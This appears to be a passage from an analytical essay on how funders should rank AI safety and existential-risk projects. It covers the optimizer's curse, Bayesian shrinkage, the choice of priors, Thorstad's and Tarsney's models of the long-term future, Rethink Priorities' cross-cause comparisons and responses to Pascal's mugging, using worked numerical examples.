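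Even if the factor of 60,000 were right, the top-ranked threat would still be the best one to pick when all the estimates are equally noisy, but not necessarily when some are more reliable than others. In a version with 50 grounded threats and 50 speculative ones, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded threat but was actually a quarter as dangerous.

However, the model ranks threats rather than the interventions a funder must choose between. A small threat may be a better target than a large one if it is cheap to remove and the large one is hard to reduce. When a funder chooses among AI safety projects, the chance of catastrophe is an input to every project's estimate, so overestimating it matters only when comparing those projects with the funding bar.

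### How shrinkage corrects an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which moves each noisy estimate towards a prior average, the value the funder would expect before seeing the estimate. If true values and errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is

α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average

with

α = 1 / (1 + error variance / true variance)

The shrinkage factor α is the weight on the estimate. In titotal's charity simulation, the prior average is 0 and the true values have a standard deviation of 100. α is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, when the errors have a standard deviation of 50, and 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, when they have one of 200. A grounded estimate of 250 lives, with the smaller errors, shrinks to 200. A speculative option, with the larger errors, would need an estimate of 1,000 to match it.

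With this correction, the evaluator no longer overestimated its pick on average. It chose a grounded option about 90% of the time and picked the right one of the two groups about 75% of the time, up from about 30%. If all the estimates have the same shrinkage factor and prior average, shrinkage changes the scores but not their order.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the solution "rather straightforward", which is true in a simulation, where the person applying the formula also chose the variances. The correction is harder to apply when values span orders of magnitude, as they seem to for AI safety projects.

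### An order that reverses twice

Suppose a funder scores each project by how many orders of magnitude its value is above that of a typical project, which scores 0. True scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A speculative project has an estimated score of 3, or 1,000 times the typical value, with an error of 2. A grounded project has an estimated score of 1, or ten times the typical value, with an error of 0.5.

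The speculative project's factor is 0.2, so its estimate shrinks to 0.6. The grounded project's factor is 0.8, so its estimate shrinks to 0.8. The grounded project now ranks first, with a median of 6.3 times the typical value, compared with 4.0 times for the speculative project.

Expected value depends on the mean, however, not the median. After shrinkage, the remaining variance is 0.8 for the speculative project and 0.2 for the grounded one. The lognormal mean formula raises their base-10 log values to about 1.5 and 1.0, so on average they are worth about 33 and 11 times as much as a typical project. The speculative project ranks first again. It has only a 42% chance of being the better of the two, but when it is better, the margin is larger on average.

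The result depends on how much projects truly differ, which the funder has to assume. The next table keeps both estimates and both errors the same and changes only the true spread. All values are multiples of the typical project.

| True spread, in orders of magnitude | Speculative: median | Grounded: median | Speculative: mean | Grounded: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
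| 1 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 33 | 11 |
| 2 | 32 | 8.7 | 6,300 | 16 |

The grounded project has the higher mean and median when the true spread is below about 0.72, and the speculative project has both when it is above about 1.27. Between those values, the speculative project has the higher mean but the grounded project has the higher median, so the ranking depends on which measure the funder uses. In the last row, the speculative project's "corrected" mean is more than six times its original estimate because so much of the mean comes from the far tail.

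An expected-value ranking uses the means, so in the middle row shrinkage cuts the speculative project's lead from a factor of 100 to about 3 but does not eliminate it. The remaining lead depends on the possibility of very high values. If no project could be more than about 30 times as good as a typical one, the two means would be roughly equal.

### Karnofsky's case against taking estimates literally

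Holden Karnofsky used shrinkage in 2011 to argue that donors shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally, even unbiased ones. In one of his examples, true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one charity's value is estimated at 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the corrected value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the corrected value is about 0.1, barely above the average.

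He also considered estimates whose errors grow in proportion to their size. If the error equals the estimate x, the corrected value is x/(1 + x²). This peaks at 0.5 when x is 1 and falls to 0.4 when x is 2 and 0.1 when x is 10, so past that peak, a donor should expect less from a higher estimate.

Karnofsky used the formula to explain why donors should prefer charities supported by several independent lines of evidence. He didn't recommend applying it to every charity. In the example with two projects, four independent estimates of 3 for the speculative project would cut its error from 2 to 1. Its factor would rise to 0.5 and its corrected estimate to 1.5, well ahead of the grounded project even by median. Four estimates that rely on the same doubtful assumption would not have this effect.

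*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* illustrates the point with an imaginary charity. Before any analysis, there is a 49.99% chance that its work is worth 0, a 50% chance that it is worth 1, and a 0.01% chance that it is worth 100. An analysis gives the correct value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. If it gives 100, the odds that the work is worth 100 quadruple, but the expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54. If the initial chance of 100 had been 1%, the same result would have raised the expected value to about 4.4, so the prior matters far more here than the analysis does.

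### The reply on behalf of existential risk charities

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* accepts this logic but argues that Karnofsky's prior is far too confident. Under a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less likely than the average, a gap that almost no evidence could overcome. Such a prior would also have failed in the past, because vaccinating people in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones.

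Karnofsky thought the conclusion would still hold under a lognormal prior. The reply points out that a donor then has to average the values, not their logarithms, which favours uncertain projects. The two-project example shows that this correction can reverse a ranking, but doesn't always.

The reply also warns against counting a prior twice. If an analyst has already lowered a suspiciously high estimate, a funder who then applies the full shrinkage factor will undervalue the project. For example, GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect of deworming on income by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment. titotal argues that adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake, since lucky trial results are one of the curse's causes.

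To test how small a prior probability would reverse the ranking, the reply treats an estimate as either right or worth nothing. One estimate from the time was that AI risk research saved about eight living people per dollar, while international aid cost about $1,000 per life saved. Aid would be the better choice only if the AI estimate had less than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being right.

That margin depends on the estimate itself, and a less favorable estimate leaves much less room for doubt. If project A averts a death for $310 when its score is right and achieves nothing when it is wrong, A meets the $1,000 bar only if the score has at least a 31% chance of being right. The reply makes a good case against extremely confident priors, but fairly ordinary doubt would be enough to rule out a project like A.

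### Where the prior comes from

Chris Smith, who worked on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, doubts that funders can choose these priors well. In Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse wrong-way reductions* (2019), he argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. One of his examples is deworming in places where nearly all infections are light. The estimate of its value starts from a study in a place with much heavier infections and applies a series of discounts, which he doubts anyone can set reliably.

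Shrinkage stops removing the bias if the prior differs from the true distribution, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. Analysts can sometimes estimate the prior from a large set of similar results. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a model of this kind for experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. The model uses each experiment's standard error as a measure of how noisy its result is, but an AI safety project's score usually has no standard error.

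On a logarithmic scale, the seven final field-building scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 orders of magnitude. This spread combines true differences and errors, and how much to attribute to each is left to judgement. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the scores is the sum of the variance of the true values and the variance of the errors. The table shows what different guesses about the errors imply.

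| Typical error in the scores | Implied true spread, in orders of magnitude | Shrinkage factor | Best score ÷ worst score after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1 | 6,200 |
| Factor of 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 1,600 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 30 |
| Factor of 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The programmes keep the same order in every row except the last, where they all tie. But the NeurIPS social event's advantage over the Atlas Fellowship could be anywhere from thousands-fold to nothing, depending on the error size, and seven scores aren't enough to tell which size is right. If some programmes' scores are noisier than others, the order could change too.

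Smith's alternatives include comparing several models, learning more and relying less on explicit estimates. Critics replied that these methods also need judgement and are also subject to the optimizer's curse. If a funder picks the project that looks good under the most models, the number of favourable models is itself a noisy estimate, and the winner's number will tend to be too high.

Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and offers a method that does without them. The funder first sets a required value, then chooses the project whose estimate could be furthest wrong before the project falls short. For a single project this robustness is

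(estimate − required value) / error scale

If the speculative and grounded projects from the earlier example only have to match a typical project, the required value is 0. The speculative project's robustness is then 3/2, or 1.5, and the grounded project's is 1/0.5, or 2, so the funder picks the grounded one. If they have to be ten times as good as a typical project, the required value is 1. The speculative project's robustness is then 1 and the grounded project's is 0, so the funder picks the speculative one. The choice switches when the required value is one-third of an order of magnitude, or about 2.2 times the typical project. With this method, the funder doesn't have to choose a prior, but still needs an error scale for each project, and the choice now depends on the required value.

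## Tiny probabilities, vast stakes and comparisons with other causes

A funder who counts future generations can make almost any project to reduce extinction risk look enormously valuable, because extinction would end present lives and prevent all future ones. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) quotes two estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of how many people are still to come, a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ and a main estimate of 10²⁴. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives on the first estimate and 10 quadrillion on the second.

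Moving from one estimate of the number of future people to the other multiplies a score by 10 billion. If every project on the list works by preventing extinction, all their scores share this input and their order stays the same. But the change doesn't multiply the value of a malaria net in the same way, so it can determine whether AI safety ranks above global health.

The estimated risk of extinction can also decide whether preventing extinction ranks above improving the future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future permanently 5% less valuable. Without the government, the world keeps 99% of the future's value on average, and with it, 95%. The size of the future scales both options equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. The government is worth having only if it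 reduces the future's value by less than 1%.

The two effects cancel only if they last equally long. Suppose the government's harm wears off after 100 years. The harm is then equivalent to losing five years of the future, while removing the 1% risk saves 1% of humanity's future. The government is therefore worthwhile only if humanity would otherwise last more than 500 years.

### Thorstad's argument about later risk

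The length of the future depends on the risks that come after this century. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much that matters. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. If r never changes, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r

That is four centuries' worth of value if r is 20%, and 999 centuries' worth if r is 0.1%.

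Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It averts extinction with probability fr. Surviving this century is worth v/r, counting the century itself, so the project is worth

fr × v/r = fv

A 10% relative cut in extinction risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is higher, the project averts more of it, but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor. If the project instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher.

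Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high have less reason to call its reduction astronomically important, but the remaining value can still be large. Suppose the catastrophe in the three-project example were extinction, and nothing else threatened extinction. Project A has a 0.1% chance of removing 40% of the risk, so f is 0.0004. With 8 billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life, and A is worth f times that, or 320 million years. Spending the same $10 million elsewhere to avert 10,000 deaths, at 50 years of life each, would save about 500,000 years. A is 640 times better even with constant risk, although its success rate is invented and may be far too high.

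The value is far higher if the danger is temporary, an assumption Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries instead of five, so the same cut is worth 2,000 times more. The next table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, in centuries of human life, when the risk is 20% throughout the dangerous period. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the value would be 0.1.

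| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A long dangerous period removes the advantage because humanity probably won't survive it. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for the person to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, survival is so unlikely that they should spend the money on enjoying the time left.

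Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser or more united, but Thorstad calculates that uniting the largest countries would make reducing the risk at most 20 times as important to whoever governs them. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, whereas the threats that worry people most come from technology.

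### Replies to Thorstad

The forum essay *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to a related paper by Thorstad, argues that preventing extinction can have very high expected value even if a funder has only some credence that later risk will be very low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could reduce the risk to almost nothing, and a 10% chance that it would survive long enough to do so. These odds lower the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, which matters little if the future would hold 10⁵² people.

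Under Thorstad's formula, a funder who thinks the risk has a 99% chance of staying at 20% and a 1% chance of falling to 0.01% next century should value the cut in risk at about 21 times fv. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance, so doubling or halving that probability almost doubles or halves the total.

It is hard to say how high the credence should be. A report by David Rhys Bernard for Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that the time of perils argument may need. If the premises are independent and each is 90% likely, the probability that all 18 hold is 15%, and the cut is worth about 300 times fv. If each is 50% likely, the probability is about one in 260,000, and the hypothesis adds less than 1% to fv. The premises are probably correlated, which would make them more likely to all hold than these figures suggest.

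*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that the credence need not be tiny. It quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or a very low probability that humanity will survive for a billion years. It also notes that the economist Nicholas Stern used a constant risk of 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a tenth of it. A funder who finds these two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, as if the risk were about 0.018% a year, because most of the average comes from the lower rate.

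For AI safety, the biggest gap in Thorstad's argument is that it sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every risk. *Space settlement and the time of perils* calls this a serious omission. It adds that with enough space settlements, only a few would need to survive for humanity to have a long future, but acknowledges that expanding into space might create worse dangers.

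One commenter on the *Contra Thorstad* essay observed that these replies change the case for reducing the risk. The original case required only a dangerous technology and many future people, but the new one also requires a technology that removes every other danger. People who don't expect superhuman AI have no reason to believe in such a technology.

### Tarsney's test of long-term effects

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) tests whether this view holds up given how hard it is to predict those effects. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would produce about 10,000 healthy years of life, with spending it to reduce the chance that humanity dies out in the next 1,000 years. For the second option, he counts only the benefits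 after those 1,000 years.

Tarsney cautiously assumes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for 1,000 years, humanity's chance of surviving would rise by just one percentage point. On that assumption, $1 million of such work would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two in 100 trillion. The benefit lasts until some event makes it irrelevant, such as a later catastrophe that destroys humanity anyway or the rise of another civilization that would have taken humanity's place had it died out. The table gives the value of survival spending as a multiple of the value of public health spending, for different yearly rates of such events.

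| Yearly rate of such events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

If humanity settles other stars, a rate ten times lower can raise the value 10,000-fold, because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. The survival spending then has the higher expected value if the rate is below 0.0135% a year. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below 0.0000012% a year, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding.

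The second switching value is so low mainly because of the cautious assumption about what $1 million can do. Tarsney mentions a rough 2017 estimate by Todd that $100 billion could cut the risk by one percentage point, which implies a cut of one in 10 million for each $1 million. With that figure, the Earth-bound model's switching value rises to 6% a year, so the survival spending would have the higher expected value at every rate in the table. A funder who wants to settle the comparison could therefore learn more by studying what the money achieves than by studying the distant future.

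Tarsney then averages over the uncertainty. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance that the yearly rate is one in a million or less. Those two chances alone make the survival spending at least 47 times as good as public health. Expected value then favours longtermism, but on some reasonable views only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

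Kruus questions whether the long-term future has positive expected value. If we know nothing about whether life will be good or bad in thousands of years, the possible good and bad futures cancel out, and only nearer benefits count. Work on existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) is then less cost-effective than some global health charities. Kruus cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance within five years, though Tarsney notes that it stayed significantly above chance. The argument also requires good and bad futures to cancel out almost exactly. If a future of 10²⁴ people has a 51% chance of being good and a 49% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is still that of 2 × 10²² good lives.

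### Rethink Priorities' comparisons between causes

In 2023 Rethink Priorities published the CURVE sequence, a series of reports on whether expected value favours work on existential risk above everything else. The series includes the cross-cause model described earlier, which by default covers only the next 1,000 years. When users extend this period, the results depend far more on how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they spread through space than on the other inputs. Rethink Priorities found that allowing for fast expansion makes existential risk work look extremely cost-effective, almost regardless of how unlikely that expansion is. But if projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity expands fastest, the same work could have a hugely negative value.

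In another report in the sequence, Laura Duffy avoids these inputs. She tests what she calls the common-sense case, which counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. The table compares some of her hypothetical $100 million projects with two real kinds of charity. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Option | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected risk cut per $1 billion | Healthy years gained per $1,000 |
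|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 basis points | 13 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | – | – | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | – | – | – | 73 |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, high weight on hens | – | – | – | 1,132 |
| Scenario 10 | 90% | 90% | 72 | 8,525 |

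Rethink Priorities concludes that a project has to cut the risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as good as malaria nets. Duffy considers scenarios 10 to 12 implausible, and the best of the others is about 44 times as good as the nets. That advantage is large but not astronomical, and a mistake about one project's effect could erase it. If project A's catastrophe were extinction, the project would cut the risk by 40 basis points per $1 billion, more than five times as much as scenario 7, so the three invented projects are optimistic examples.

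The comparison with animal charities depends on how much a hen's welfare counts relative to a person's. Changing that input moves the cage-free campaigns from below scenario 3 to above scenario 7. A ranking of AI safety projects doesn't use this input, so a funder could rank those projects correctly and still not know whether its money would do more good if spent on hens.

Jack Malde's *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* accepts that preventing extinction may have overwhelming value only in a few unlikely scenarios, but objects that the CURVE sequence considers only extinction. Survival is easy to undo, but other outcomes may be permanent, such as which country first develops AGI or how well people treat digital minds. Influencing one of these could have a lasting effect that the sequence's arguments don't address.

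Readers also disputed how much weight long-range estimates deserve. In another report, Bernard used trials from development economics to measure how fast uncertainty grows with time, and concluded that a funder should trust longer-term estimates less. A commenter on Malde's post replied that prior uncertainty about the true effect might grow just as fast. Shrinkage depends on the ratio of the two uncertainties, so the weight on the estimate wouldn't fall in that case.

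### Why tiny probabilities are hard to estimate

A calculation can produce a probability of one in a billion, but nobody is that sure that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could misapply it, or someone could have made an arithmetical mistake. The overall probability is

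P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an event has a one in a billion chance of happening if an argument is sound and a one in 1,000 chance if it is flawed, and the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the event's overall probability, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure calculated from the argument alone.

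Refining the calculation then makes little difference. If a better model lowered the first term to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total. Ord and colleagues show how serious the problem can be using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth.

The same arithmetic applies to a project's tiny chance of doing good, except that the second term can be negative. Suppose a project is supposed to cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and the argument for it again has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If projects with flawed arguments raise the risk by two in a million on average, the chance of a flaw adds two in a billion to the expected risk. The project then does more harm than good in expectation, even though the argument for it is 99.9%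 likely to be sound.

This problem affects ordinary probabilities much less. If an argument implies a 5% risk, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is worthless and the risk is zero, the overall risk is still 4%.

### Responses to Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you tomorrow with an unimaginably large reward. You don't believe the promise, but you can't give it a probability of zero. However small a probability you give it, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A ranking that depends on a one in 10¹⁸ chance of a vast future has the same structure.

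Some people accept the result. Malde finds the justification for maximizing expected value stronger than that for any rival theory, and doubts that the rivals do better on hard cases. The *Contra Thorstad* essay argues against escaping the result by assuming that larger promises are less believable, so that the probability shrinks as fast as the reward grows. Any doubt about that rule undermines it, according to the essay, because a 1% chance that the probability doesn't shrink is enough to leave a huge expected value. But the essay also accepts that an infinitely valuable future has some chance of occurring. As a commenter pointed out, every option then has an infinite expected value, so the method can no longer rank them.

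A funder can keep expected value and limit the stakes instead. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes theories in which value has an upper bound. If no future could be worth more than 1,000 centuries of present human life, a one in 10¹⁸ chance of the best possible future is worth about seven hours of one person's life. Choosing the bound is difficult because raising it a millionfold could raise an intervention's score a millionfold.

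Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is simpler, but it isn't clear which probability to compare with the threshold. Project A has a one in 1,000 chance of success and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 40 in a million. If 100 donors share its cost equally, each donor cuts the chance of catastrophe by only 0.4 in a million. With a threshold of one in a million, every donor should ignore the effect of their own gift, even though the project's effect is well above the threshold.

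The choice of threshold also matters. Tarsney removes the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to a given probability, and asks how much must be removed before the preferred option changes. On pessimistic assumptions, removing outcomes with a probability of one in 10¹⁸ or less could be enough to favour public health. On optimistic assumptions, the threshold could have to be one in 100 million or higher. A threshold of one in a billion would therefore favour public health on the pessimistic assumptions and longtermism on the optimistic ones.

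Stochastic dominance replaces the threshold with a rule against choosing a dominated option. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Suppose a funder can either save one life for certain or take a one in a million chance of saving 2 million. Neither option dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least one person and only the second can save 2 million. The funder may therefore choose either, although the second has twice the expected value.

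Tarsney has argued that this changes once we include everything the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the total value of the world is so uncertain that each extra life saved raises the chance of passing any given level by about the same amount. The long shot saves two lives on average, so it is more likely to pass every level, and the rule requires it. If the promised reward is much larger than the uncertainty about the rest of the world, the long shot becomes optional again. Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is probably large enough to require work on existential risk when that work has the higher expected value, but that other reasonable estimates could lead to the opposite answer. The uncertainty about the rest of the world also has to be independent of the choice, and it may not be. For example, doubts about what makes a life valuable affect estimates of both the project's value and the value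 of the rest of the world.

Rethink Priorities distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion: aversion to the worst outcomes, to making no difference or doing harm, and to unclear probabilities. Aversion to the worst outcomes strengthens the case for preventing extinction, while aversion to doing harm weakens it. In Duffy's report, even a slight aversion to doing harm made a project worse than doing nothing if it had a 45% chance of backfiring, given that it had any effect. Projects with a 10% chance of backfiring were still better than doing nothing under a small to moderate aversion.

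Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, raises the more disturbing objection that preventing extinction makes a long miserable future more likely, as well as a long happy one. Suppose the outlook is as follows, and a donation changes the chances in the proportions Pettigrew uses.

| Future | Value | Chance | Change from the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 100 | 10% | +3 in a million |
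| Mediocre | 10 | 50% | +2 in a million |
| Early extinction | 0 | 39% | −6 in a million |
| Long and miserable | −100 | 1% | +1 in a million |

The donation raises expected value by 0.00022. Pettigrew uses a risk-averse theory that starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each step to the next better outcome, giving less weight to unlikely gains. If the weight is the square of the probability of doing at least that well, the donation lowers the total by about 0.00008. A charity that made extinction slightly more likely would raise the total, so adopting risk aversion to avoid one unwelcome conclusion may lead to a worse one.

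The last response is to limit how much any one argument can count, which Holden Karnofsky calls cluster thinking. The funder looks at the decision from several perspectives, rather than multiplying everything together in one model, and caps the influence of each perspective, especially if it is uncertain. Suppose a safety project is a million times as good as malaria nets according to a model of the far future, but only a tenth as good according to each of two other perspectives, such as the track record of similar projects and the judgement of outside experts. On a logarithmic scale, the scores are +6, −1 and −1, which add up to +4, so the project wins. If each score is capped at one order of magnitude, the total is −1 and the project loses.

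In this example the switching value of the cap is two orders of magnitude, and the method gives the funder no rule for setting the cap. The result also depends on how the funder counts perspectives, since two that rest on the same evidence each get a vote. Cluster thinking protects a funder from a single bad argument, but it can also lead the funder to underrate a good one. If the argument about the far future is right, for example, the cap excludes most of the value at stake.

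### The case without tiny probabilities or a vast future

Many people who work on AI safety think they need none of these responses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". The expert panel's median of 5% by 2100 fits that description. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA. Those engineers, too, had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that rough probabilities based on expert judgement are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice.

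In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk can be justified without placing any value on later generations. He starts from what people already pay to avoid dying. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per head.

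This avoids the tail inputs that dominate the longtermist models, but it depends more on ordinary ones. In a model with 10²⁴ future people, a project could be a million times less effective than expected and still outperform malaria nets. In the common-sense case, scenario 4 does worse than the nets if it is ten times less effective than expected. Jones's result also depends on how much spending lowers the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, it would not be worth paying for, even though people would be right to fear AI.

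### A large risk and a small chance of changing it

A 5% risk of catastrophe isn't tiny, but one project's chance of preventing the catastrophe may be, so both sides of the argument can be right about different probabilities. Anyone who calls AI safety a Pascal's mugging because a $1,000 donation has a minuscule chance of mattering would also have to object to voting in a national election. However, a 5% risk doesn't by itself show that the donation would do anything to reduce it.

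It is useful to check whether small chances add up when many people act on them. Suppose a funder spends $1 billion on 100 projects like A, each with an independent 0.1% chance of removing the same 40% of a 10% risk. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%, so the programme as a whole is an ordinary gamble even though each project is very unlikely to succeed. On average, the programme lowers the risk by 0.38 percentage points.

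If all 100 projects depend on the same doubtful idea, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 0.1% however much the funder spends. The risk then falls by 0.004 points on average, no more than one project would achieve alone. A single project's score is the same whether the projects are independent or succeed and fail together, so a funder has to ask separately why its chance of success is small.
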